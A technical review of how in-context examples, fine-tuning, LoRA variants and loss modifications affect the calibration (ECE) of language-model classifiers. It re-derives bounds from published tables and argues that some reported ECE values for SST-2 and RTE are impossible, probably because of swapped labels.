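| 0.95 | Positive, 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | Positive, 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | Negative, 0.70 | 0.83 |

Top-label ECE can miss much of this bias, because the two errors may cancel.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the choice and order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, among them Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets, so order still mattered almost as much as the choice of examples, but both effects were small. The prompts contained at least eight examples, which probably reduced the sensitivity. The study did not measure calibration.

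The direction of the bias can also differ between models. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 leaned away from the labels it had seen most recently, the opposite of GPT-3. The effect faded as the number of examples rose from three to 20. They also found that an example shifts the model more strongly towards its label when the model had given that label a low probability. A mislabelled or atypical example could therefore harm predictions out of proportion to its share of the prompt.

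In *Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most ways of choosing a single example gave much worse results than using no example. The paper attributes this to label imbalance, which is unavoidable with one example. Results were best with four examples.

### LLaMA with zero to eight examples

Much of what people say about calibration and the number of examples comes from a study that Zhang and colleagues first posted in December 2023. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion weights. For each test text they drew up to eight examples at random from the training set. They repeated every experiment ten times, averaged the results and computed ECE with ten bins. The table shows their main results for LLaMA-30B. The RTE task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, and CB is a similar task with a third option, "neither".

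| Dataset (labels) | Measure | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | Accuracy | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| | ECE | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| AGNews (4) | Accuracy | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| | ECE | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| RTE (2) | Accuracy | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.747 | 0.738 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
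| | ECE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| CB (3) | Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.789 | 0.834 | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| | ECE | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.192 | 0.181 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which accuracy and calibration error rise together when a prompt has fewer than four examples, and they conclude that calibration improves again with more examples. The SST-2 results fit this description best, but the AGNews results contradict it, because the first example more than doubled accuracy and cut ECE to a sixth of its zero-shot value.

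Another experiment, using LLaMA-7B on SST-2, tested whether the benefit comes from the information in the examples or just from a longer prompt. It compared prompts containing different examples with prompts that repeated one labelled review, and with prompts that repeated one review but gave its label only once, at the end.

| Prompt | Accuracy, 2 examples | 4 | 8 | ECE, 2 examples | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
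| Different examples | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| One labelled review, repeated | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| One review repeated, label given once | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 |

Different examples gave the most accurate labels and the lowest ECE at every length. Repeating a review together with its label also helped, perhaps because it reinforced the format, but eight copies of one example gave lower accuracy than two different examples.

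### What the trade-off consists of

The rise in ECE for LLaMA-30B on SST-2 reflected underconfidence, not overconfidence. With one example, the model mislabeled 7.0% of inputs, so overconfident bins can contribute at most 0.070 to ECE, the amount they would add if every confidence were 1. The published ECE is 0.163, which leaves at least 0.093 for underconfidence. This minimum is twice the one derived earlier from mean confidence alone. The same calculation works for every number of examples.

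| Examples | ECE | Most that overconfidence can contribute | Least that underconfidence must contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.044 |

Underconfidence outweighs overconfidence in every row, so the model's mean confidence is always below its accuracy. Lowering its confidence would therefore make its calibration worse. The first example greatly improved accuracy, but confidence did not rise as much. LLaMA-13B and Mistral-7B also show some underconfidence on SST-2 with every number of examples from one to eight.

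Zhang and colleagues report different ECEs in their main results and appendix for some of the same experiments. For SST-2 with one example, the ECE is 0.163 in the main results and 0.339 in the appendix, with the same accuracy. The larger value would imply more underconfidence, so the conclusion holds with either value.

The results on CB are similar. LLaMA-30B's mean confidence was 0.566 with one example and 0.629 with four, while its accuracy was 0.696 and 0.814. But the exact ECEs on CB are not very reliable, because the test set probably has only 56 texts (LLaMA's zero-shot accuracies on it are all multiples of 1/56). With so few texts, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.1 if its confidences filled five to seven bins.

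Chance may explain all of LLaMA-30B's rise in ECE on RTE, from 0.023 to 0.051. Tan and colleagues used an RTE test set of 277 texts. If Zhang and colleagues used the same one, a perfectly calibrated classifier would by chance have an ECE of about 0.02 with all its confidences in one bin and about 0.05 with them spread over five. Adding examples may only have spread LLaMA-30B's confidences over more bins.

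The low zero-shot ECE values are also weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem. LLaMA-30B's mean zero-shot confidence on AGNews is 0.214. Rescaled probabilities can't be below 0.25 for the most probable of four labels, so Zhang and colleagues must have used raw probabilities for that figure. On CB, the mean zero-shot confidence was 0.193 and the accuracy was 0.500. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the two, which is 0.307, but the published ECE is 0.069, so it must have been calculated from other probabilities, most likely rescaled ones.

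Whether zero-shot prompts are well calibrated therefore depends on how one measures confidence. With raw probabilities, zero-shot LLaMA-30B was severely underconfident on CB, and its calibration was about as bad as its worst result with examples. With rescaled probabilities, it may have been well calibrated, but it was right only half the time. Without examples, the two smaller LLaMA models classified 48.3% of SST-2 reviews correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The SST-2 prompt that Zhang and colleagues print contains no instruction and doesn't name the labels, so a base model had little information about the task. The two models' ECEs were low, at 0.038 and 0.051, only because their confidence was also near one half.

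ECE varies less regularly with the number of examples in models that can already do the task without them, such as the three tuned assistants, Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat. Zero-shot prompts gave these assistants their lowest ECE in five of 11 cases, compared with 13 of 20 for the five base models. The 11 cases exclude Alpaca on CB, because its published accuracies are identical to LLaMA-7B's on RTE and are probably a copying error. Vicuna's ECE on RTE fell from 0.234 without examples to 0.052 with eight, but on AGNews it rose from 0.063 to 0.109.

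The study did find that clear overconfidence raised ECE in a different kind of task, reasoning questions for which the prompts asked LLaMA to write an explanation before answering. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, four examples raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 0.356 to 0.644 and its ECE from 0.048 to 0.283, and nearly all its confidences were above 0.8. The "trade-off" thus covers both underconfidence and overconfidence, so a rise in ECE after adding examples to a plain text classifier does not by itself show that the classifier has become overconfident.

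### Newer models and similar examples

Dhar and colleagues report the most useful recent measurements, which they took as a baseline for their correction method, CalibFormer. They used instruction-tuned models, named the labels in an instruction and rescaled the probabilities over those labels, which avoids the problems with LLaMA's zero-shot confidences. They chose examples either at random or by similarity to the text being classified. The open-weight models classified 300 texts per run, usually over ten runs. The values below are smooth ECEs, averaged over eight datasets, or four for Gemini.

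| Model | ECE, random examples | ECE, similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 |

The choice of model matters more here than the choice of examples. Similar examples lowered ECE in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one.

The results for Phi-4-mini suggest why similar examples help.

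| Dataset (labels) | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, similar | ECE, random | ECE, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, harmful prompts (15) | 0.264 | 0.552 | 0.465 | 0.249 |
| MASSIVE, assistant requests (60) | 0.585 | 0.830 | 0.212 | 0.107 |
| MetaTool, choice of software tool (47) | 0.618 | 0.844 | 0.230 | 0.094 |
| Wikitoxic, toxic comments (2) | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions (4) | 0.525 | 0.571 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
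| CommonsenseQA (5) | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.218 | 0.183 |
| When2Call, whether to use a tool (3) | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.364 | 0.331 |
| Amazon Counterfactual, product reviews (2) | 0.780 | 0.766 | 0.153 | 0.171 |

ECE fell most on the three datasets where accuracy rose most, and it rose on the only dataset where accuracy fell. Those three datasets have 15 to 60 labels, so a few random examples will often omit the right label, while examples similar to the input are more likely to include it.

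Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so Phi's was at most 0.85 with random examples and 0.88 with similar ones, averaged over the datasets. If Phi was overconfident throughout, which fits Dhar and colleagues' description of modern language models, its confidence rose by about three percentage points and its accuracy by 11. In that case, calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already high. The reverse happened with LLaMA on SST-2, where accuracy rose past confidence.

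Similar examples may also worsen calibration. On Amazon Counterfactual, where the classifier decides whether a review describes something that did not happen, they raised ECE for Phi, Gemma (from 0.142 to 0.189) and Gemini. Similar reviews may often share a label, which would strengthen the bias towards labels that are frequent in the prompt, but Dhar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

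Increasing the number of examples had a smaller effect than choosing similar ones. For Phi-4-mini, ECE fell only slightly on average as examples were added, although accuracy usually rose. Averaged over the three open-weight models, ECE was 0.190 with three to ten examples and 0.181 with five to 15. Results on single datasets were less predictable. On When2Call, for example, calibration worsened with more examples while accuracy stayed about the same. The averages show no hump like the one Zhang and colleagues described. The tables have no zero-shot results, so they can't show whether the first few examples improved or worsened calibration.

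Two other studies compare in-context examples with zero-shot prompts, and neither finds a simple benefit. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested Qwen models that process images as well as text. Four or eight examples did not consistently improve calibration, and the average probability that the models assigned to their correct predictions fell, in both tuned and untuned models. For LLaMA, by contrast, examples raised confidence.

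In *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), adding examples lowered the ECE of one set of model probabilities from 0.447 to 0.235, but AUROC also fell, from 0.713 to 0.584. AUROC was also lower with examples in three other sets of results, falling from 0.747 to 0.532 in one of them. This can make a gate worse overall, because a conversion table could have lowered the ECE but can't restore the lost discrimination.

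### Hundreds of examples

Some models now accept prompts long enough for hundreds of examples. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights on such prompts. On AGNews, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA, the first few examples removed most of the entropy from the label probabilities, and later ones added little. On harder puzzles about the order of up to seven objects, the first examples changed little, and the large gains came only after several hundred. Accuracy generally rose as entropy fell, although Qwen1.5-7B was sometimes as accurate on the puzzles with ten examples as with 240.

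Filling the prompt with copies of the same four or ten examples did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty the way new examples did. This agrees with the result for repeated reviews in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and suggests that the model uses the examples' content as well as their format.

Wang and colleagues recommend using many examples because accuracy and confidence rise together. However, a classifier that is calibrated on average stays that way only if both rise by the same amount. If extra examples raise accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90 and mean confidence from 0.85 to 0.96, the labels improve and entropy probably falls, but the classifier becomes overconfident by six points. In their results for Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC, which measures discrimination, stayed high and fluctuated little as the number of examples grew, so any overconfidence that developed could probably be corrected.

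## Fine-tuned classifiers and why their confidence outruns their accuracy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training labels. Base models learn next-token prediction with the same loss and tend to be well calibrated, but fine-tuned classifiers are often overconfident. The main difference is the amount of data. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text with little repetition, whereas fine-tuning may go through a few hundred labelled texts dozens of times, until the model labels all of them correctly.

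### Why the loss keeps raising confidence

For one training text, the slope of the loss with respect to z_k, the score (or logit) of label k before the softmax, is

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where p_k is the predicted probability and the target t_k is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. Each training step moves the scores against this slope. It raises the true label's score as long as that label's probability is below 1, and lowers every other score as long as its probability is above 0. The softmax never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the push weakens but never ends.

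With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap g between their scores and equals 1 / (1 + e^−g).

| Gap | Confidence | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 |

Once a classifier labels every training text correctly, doubling the gaps between its logits still lowers the training loss without changing any predicted label. On new texts, the same doubling lowers the loss slightly on each correct prediction and raises it a lot on each mistake.

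Mistakes on the training texts would limit this growth because, as in next-token training, the average loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy. Fine-tuning therefore tends to calibrate a classifier on its training texts. If the classifier gets all of them right, the matching confidence is 1. If it is almost as confident on new texts but gets only 75% of them right, its ECE is close to 0.25. On this account, overconfidence is roughly the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy.

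Experiments with other neural networks, mostly image classifiers, fit this account. *ESD* (2023), which proposes a calibration measure for use in training, shows ECE approaching zero on the training data while rising on the test data. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) traced a rise in test NLL late in training entirely to misclassified images, since the NLL of correctly classified ones kept falling. A network can widen the gaps between its logits by enlarging its weights. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) found that final-layer weights grew much larger under cross-entropy than under a modified version of it.

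### Training-set size, repetition and early stopping

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, measured how calibration changes with training set size. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on subsets of Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each, and tested every version on the same 1,267 sentences. Each run took 5,000 steps with four examples per step, so the model saw each example far more often when the subset was small.

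| Training examples | Passes through them | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 0.685 | 0.294 | 0.979 |
| 640 | 31 | 0.711 | 0.268 | 0.979 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 0.756 | 0.210 | 0.966 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.807 | 0.076 | 0.883 |

The last column is the highest mean confidence that the other two figures allow, and it is the actual mean if the model was overconfident throughout. In that case, a little more than half of the fall in ECE came from better accuracy and the rest from lower confidence. The experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of repeating each one less.

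Fine-tuning therefore does not inherently harm calibration. NLL, which also reflects accuracy, shows the same contrast between small and large training sets. In the same study, fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on 640 Winogrande examples raised its accuracy from 0.511 to 0.760 but also raised its NLL from 1.656 to 2.614. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of Circuit Logic, a task about the output of random logic circuits, raised accuracy from 0.387 to 0.842 and lowered NLL from 2.007 to 0.294.

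Stopping training early can limit overconfidence, but accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. Suppose a classifier has a validation accuracy of 75.0% and a mean confidence of 0.78 after two passes through the training data, and an accuracy of 75.2% and a mean confidence of 0.97 after ten. Choosing the more accurate version means keeping the second, which is overconfident by 22 points instead of three. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on questions it could already answer, and found that accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising.

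Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and compared the checkpoint at 5,000 steps with the one that had the highest validation accuracy. On the 640-example Winogrande set, ECE was 0.312 at 5,000 steps and 0.308 at the most accurate checkpoint. The difference was larger on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, where ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.098. Choosing the checkpoint by validation NLL makes more sense for a classifier whose confidence matters, because NLL rises when the model becomes more certain of its mistakes.

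### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and classification heads

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, together called an adapter, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains only 65,536 weights.

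Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train about 6 million weights, less than 0.1% of Llama 2 7B's total. That is still more than 9,000 weights for each of the 640 Winogrande training examples, so LoRA may not prevent a model from fitting every training label.

Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning and LoRA on Llama 3 8B with ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Full fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.298 and an accuracy of 0.668, while LoRA had an ECE of 0.165 and an accuracy of 0.814. If both models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidences were about 0.97 and 0.98, so full fine-tuning had the higher ECE because it was less accurate, not because it was more confident. The runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, which may explain the difference in accuracy.

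A classification head is a new output layer that gives one score per label instead of scoring the model's whole vocabulary. Its probabilities cover only the permitted labels, so there is no need to choose between raw and rescaled confidence. The loss is the same, however, and still pushes the model towards certainty. Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model from 2019, with a head and LoRA. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, its accuracy was 0.728 and its ECE 0.209. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages with 9,427 training examples, its accuracy was 0.772 and its ECE only 0.053. These results don't show whether a head is better calibrated than label words, because Yang and colleagues didn't train the same model with both.

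### Averaging over many possible adapters

Fine-tuning produces one adapter, but when training examples are few, many other adapters would fit them about as well and give different predictions on new texts. Averaging the adapters' probabilities lowers confidence where their predictions differ. Suppose three adapters produce gaps of 8, 4 and 0 between the scores of two classes for the same text. The mean gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98, but the average of the three probabilities is 0.83.

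An ensemble gets its adapters from separate training runs. Laplace-LoRA, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced, needs only one run:

1. Train a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way.
2. Estimate how steeply the loss rises as the adapter's weights move away from their trained values. Where it hardly rises, the training data say little about the weights.
3. Treat the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a wide spread in the flat directions and a narrow one in the steep directions.
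4. For each new text, work out the resulting distribution of label scores, draw samples from it and average their probabilities.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after 5,000 steps. All the tasks are multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, and the classifier compares the probabilities of the permitted answers.

| Dataset (training examples) | Accuracy, one adapter | ECE, one adapter | ECE, three adapters | ECE, Laplace-LoRA |
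|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small (640) | 0.674 | 0.312 | 0.247 | 0.021 |
| ARC-Easy (2,251) | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.054 |
| Winogrande-medium (2,558) | 0.734 | 0.230 | 0.179 | 0.074 |
| OpenBookQA (4,957) | 0.787 | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.064 |
| BoolQ (9,427) | 0.861 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.021 |

On Winogrande-small, the ordinary adapter's ECE is close to 0.326, its maximum for an overconfident classifier. The NLL of 3.15 shows that the score gaps had become wide. A right answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so its loss is at most 0.69. Even if every right answer had that loss, the wrong answers would have an average loss of 8.2, which means a score gap of about eight in favour of the wrong option.

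The ensembles helped much less than Laplace-LoRA, perhaps because adapters trained on the same examples make many of the same mistakes with high confidence. Laplace-LoRA hardly changed accuracy, and it was less successful at improving calibration on unfamiliar material. Adapters trained on OpenBookQA had ECEs of 0.34 to 0.38 on exam questions about computer science, engineering, law and health, and Laplace-LoRA lowered these only to between 0.16 and 0.26.

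Later methods build the uncertainty into training or add it with less computation. BLoB (2024) learns a mean and a variance for every weight in the LoRA matrix A. ScalaBL (2025) learns variances for only r numbers per layer, where r is the rank. TFB (2025) adds as much random noise to a finished adapter as it can without noticeably raising the loss on the training data. Samplawski and colleagues compared them on ARC-Challenge with five sizes of Qwen3.

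| Model | Accuracy, one adapter | ECE, one adapter | Ten adapters | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.601 | 0.363 | 0.245 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.122 | 0.224 |
| 1.7B | 0.780 | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.183 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.145 |
| 4B | 0.887 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.319 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 8B | 0.912 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.429 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| 14B | 0.935 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.457 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

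With one adapter, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.96 and 0.99 at every model size, so confidence was probably close to 1 in all five models. The larger models have a lower ECE mainly because their accuracy is closer to 1.

Laplace-LoRA failed to calibrate the larger models. Its accuracy with the 8B model was 0.879, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.121 of its ECE of 0.429, and the rest must be underconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues kept the settings from the original implementation, which may not suit these models. BLoB did consistently well, but temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter after training, had a lower ECE at every size except the smallest.

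With 160 Winogrande examples, BLoB gave the smallest Qwen3 model an ECE of 0.020, but its accuracy was 0.502, about the same as random guessing.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates the adapter's weights from a small random matrix and learns that matrix's distribution during training. On Winogrande-small, Llama 2 7B's ECE was 0.049 with this method and 0.308 with ordinary LoRA. The real improvement is probably smaller, because Lin and colleagues trained the new method with label smoothing, which itself lowers confidence, and chose its checkpoints by NLL. They say they chose checkpoints by NLL for every method, but their ECEs for ordinary LoRA, including the standard deviations, are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published for checkpoints chosen by accuracy.

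The new method's NLL on Winogrande-small was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 of a classifier that always gives both options 50%. Laplace-LoRA had a higher ECE, 0.078, but a better NLL, 0.66. The new method must have made some very confident mistakes that barely affected its ECE.

Averaging also increases running time. Lin and colleagues measured 2.8 times the ordinary time for their method with four samples per text, and 6.3 times for BLoB.

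### Changing the loss

With K labels, label smoothing changes the true label's target to 1 − ε + ε/K and every other target to ε/K. If ε is 0.1 and there are two labels, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The slope p_k − t_k is then zero at a confidence of 0.95, where the score gap is 2.9, and any wider gap raises the loss. This limit doesn't depend on accuracy on new texts, so a classifier that is right 70% of the time could still be overconfident by 25 points, and one that is right 99% of the time would become underconfident.

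A confidence penalty subtracts β times the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the loss, so spreading probability over more options lowers the loss. The penalty is stronger when it covers more options. With two labels and β = 0.1, the loss stops falling only when the gap between the logits reaches about 10, a confidence of 0.99995. If the penalty covers all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, and the wrong ones share their probability equally, the same β stops confidence at about 0.77.

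Margin-based label smoothing penalises score gaps directly, in proportion to how far they exceed a chosen margin.

Wang and colleagues tested all three with LoRA on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell when they applied the penalties to every training example, so the results below come from their method CogCalib, which applies them only where the model's loss is already low.

| Training loss | Accuracy, Winogrande-small | ECE | Accuracy, Winogrande-medium | ECE |
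|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.780 | 0.205 | 0.845 | 0.148 |
| Label smoothing | 0.801 | 0.089 | 0.845 | 0.041 |
| Margin-based smoothing | 0.792 | 0.094 | 0.847 | 0.031 |
| Confidence penalty | 0.803 | 0.070 | 0.847 | 0.010 |

Accuracy did not fall here, but it did in some other cases. On Winogrande-small, label smoothing lowered Qwen2.5 7B's ECE from 0.195 to 0.111 and its accuracy from 0.784 to 0.770. On the same dataset, the confidence penalty lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy by two percentage points and its ECE only from 0.170 to 0.160. On BoolQ, margin-based smoothing lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.095 to 0.024 and its accuracy by half a percentage point. Accuracy differences of this size could be due to chance, because the Winogrande test set has 1,267 sentences and the BoolQ set has 3,270 questions.

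The confidence penalty also seems sensitive to the value of β. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.072 with β = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used in all their multiple-choice tests. With β at 0.05, 0.075 or 0.125, ECE was between 0.154 and 0.159, only slightly better than the 0.165 from ordinary training.

Another approach adds a measure of calibration error to the loss. *ESD* points out that ordinary training already brings calibration error on the training texts close to zero, so the extra term has little left to correct, even though the classifier may be badly calibrated on new texts. One remedy is to split the training data and compute the calibration term on texts that the main loss doesn't use.

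Keeping the size of the scores constant during training avoids the need for such a measure. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that this improved the calibration of image classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, was 75.12%, compared with 75.23% with the ordinary loss.

### Training on prompts that contain examples

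Supervised in-context learning (SICL) keeps the ordinary loss but varies the input by resampling the labelled examples in the prompt at each training step, so the same text follows different examples each time it comes up.

Li and colleagues found SICL slightly better calibrated than SFT on unseen datasets, and they suggest that SICL's changing combinations of texts act as extra data. From 50 labelled texts, SFT can make 50 different prompts. SICL with three examples per prompt can make 50 × 49 × 48 × 47, or about 5.5 million, so the model almost never processes the same prompt twice. If this makes the training labels harder to memorise, training accuracy should stay closer to test accuracy, and confidence should rise less.

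The extra variety is less than the count suggests, because there are still only 50 texts and 50 labels to learn. A model that ignores the examples in the prompt can memorise these texts and labels just as it would in SFT. Li and colleagues also suggest that the examples supply useful information of their own. Putting the same three examples in every prompt would help to separate the two explanations, since it would keep the information but remove the variety.

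## Four setups compared on the same seven datasets

Most of the studies so far cover one or two of the four setups, each with its own models and datasets, so their ECEs can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues ran all four setups on one model and the same seven datasets. They concluded that supervised tuning suits datasets the model has not seen, while in-context learning with a correction may be better for datasets it has seen. But eight of their 28 main ECEs cannot be right, and the other 20 only partly support their conclusion.

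In the 2024 workshop paper *Can Large Language Models Achieve Calibration with In-Context Learning?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues stressed that accuracy and calibration are hard to improve together. The abstract of the version published in July 2025 omits that claim and adds the advice about seen and unseen data.

### Model, datasets and training

The model is Flan-T5-large, which has 783 million weights. Google made the Flan-T5 models by instruction-tuning its older T5 models on a collection of 1,836 tasks and 15 million training examples (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023, *The Flan Collection*). Some of the prompts contain worked examples and some don't, so Flan-T5 was trained on both the in-context and the zero-shot format. When Longpre and colleagues trained a larger Flan-T5 without the worked-example prompts, its average score on tasks from the collection fell from 74.8 to 62.2 with examples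 in the prompt, but only from 73.8 to 72.5 without them.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Training texts | Seen by Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 50 | Yes |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 2 | 50 | Yes |
| ANLI | The same with "maybe", on deliberately difficult texts | 3 | 50 | Yes |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, from "terrible" to "great" | 5 | 50 | Unclear |
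| Manifestos | Policy area of sentences from party manifestos | 8 | 800 | No |
| Hate Speech | Hateful, neutral or supportive comments | 3 | 50 | No |
| NLU++ | Intents of bank customers, as yes-or-no questions | 2 | 50 | No |

Other work on the Flan collection confirms the three entries marked "yes". *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists SST-2, RTE and ANLI among 25 datasets taken from the collection. *SMART* (2024) lists the first round of ANLI, which Li and colleagues mainly use, among the collection's most representative tasks.

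It is harder to say whether Flan-T5 saw SST-5 in training. SST-5 extends SST-2 with finer labels, so the model may have trained on some of the same sentences labelled only "positive" or "negative". Li and colleagues call SST-5 "possibly seen" in one passage. But they also report that SICL beat SFT by an average of 1.23 points on unseen datasets, and their results give an average close to that only if SST-5 counts as unseen.

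In the ICL and SICL setups, each prompt contained three labelled examples. For SFT and SICL, Li and colleagues trained on the small sets in the table for at most 200 passes. On every dataset except NLU++, they checked accuracy or F1 every ten training steps and stopped after five checks without improvement. They meant this to limit overconfidence, although accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

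The comparison uses ten-bin ECE, with values below 0.2 counted as calibrated. This limit is generous. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, so it passes whenever it is right more than 80% of the time.

### The published results

The table gives the main results for Flan-T5-large. For NLU++ the paper reports F1 instead of accuracy.

| Dataset | Measure | Zero-shot | ICL | SFT | SICL |
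|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 0.947 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| | ECE (implausible) | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| RTE | Accuracy | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.886 |
| | ECE (implausible) | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| ANLI | Accuracy | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.616 | 0.639 |
| | ECE | 0.356 | 0.351 | 0.316 | 0.280 |
| SST-5 | Accuracy | 0.526 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.543 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.403 | 0.360 |
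| Manifestos | Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.193 | 0.375 | 0.381 |
| | ECE | 0.432 | 0.476 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| Hate Speech | Accuracy | 0.397 | 0.402 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| | ECE | 0.318 | 0.271 | 0.354 | 0.193 |
| NLU++ | F1 | 0.292 | 0.401 | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| | ECE | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

Adding three examples to the prompt changed Flan-T5's results little. Accuracy moved by at most about two percentage points on every dataset except NLU++, and ECE rose on two of the five datasets with plausible ECE values and fell on the other three. Unlike LLaMA, Flan-T5 already gave answers in the right form without the examples.

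Training made a much bigger difference. On the three unseen datasets, it more than doubled F1 for NLU++ and raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points for the other two. Accuracy rose by about one point on SST-2 and two points on RTE, tasks the model could already do.

### Why the values for SST-2 and RTE cannot be right

Zero-shot Flan-T5 labels 94.7% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, but its published ECE is 0.907. With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, the highest ECE possible at that accuracy is 1 − 0.947/2, or 0.527. The other seven published ECEs for SST-2 and RTE also exceed their highest possible values, which lie between 0.52 and 0.57.

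That limit would not apply if Li and colleagues had used raw probabilities. Their published NLL rules this explanation out, provided it is the usual average per text and comes from the same probabilities. ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome. Call the probability of the true label p. If the prediction is right, the distance is 1 − p. If it is wrong, the distance equals the confidence, which is at most 1 − p because the labels share a total of at most one. The average of p is never lower than its geometric mean, e^(−NLL), so

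ECE ≤ 1 − average p ≤ 1 − e^(−NLL)

For zero-shot SST-2, the NLL is 0.147, so ECE can be at most 0.14. All eight published ECE values for SST-2 and RTE exceed this limit, while the 20 values for the other datasets fall within it.

Swapped labels would explain the numbers. If the evaluation code exchanged the two labels when it computed ECE, it would count right predictions as wrong, and the accuracy of 0.947 would become 0.053. With a mean confidence of 0.960, the ECE would then be the published 0.960 − 0.053 = 0.907. The real gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.960 − 0.947, or about 0.01. The same arithmetic gives a mean confidence for each of the other setups.

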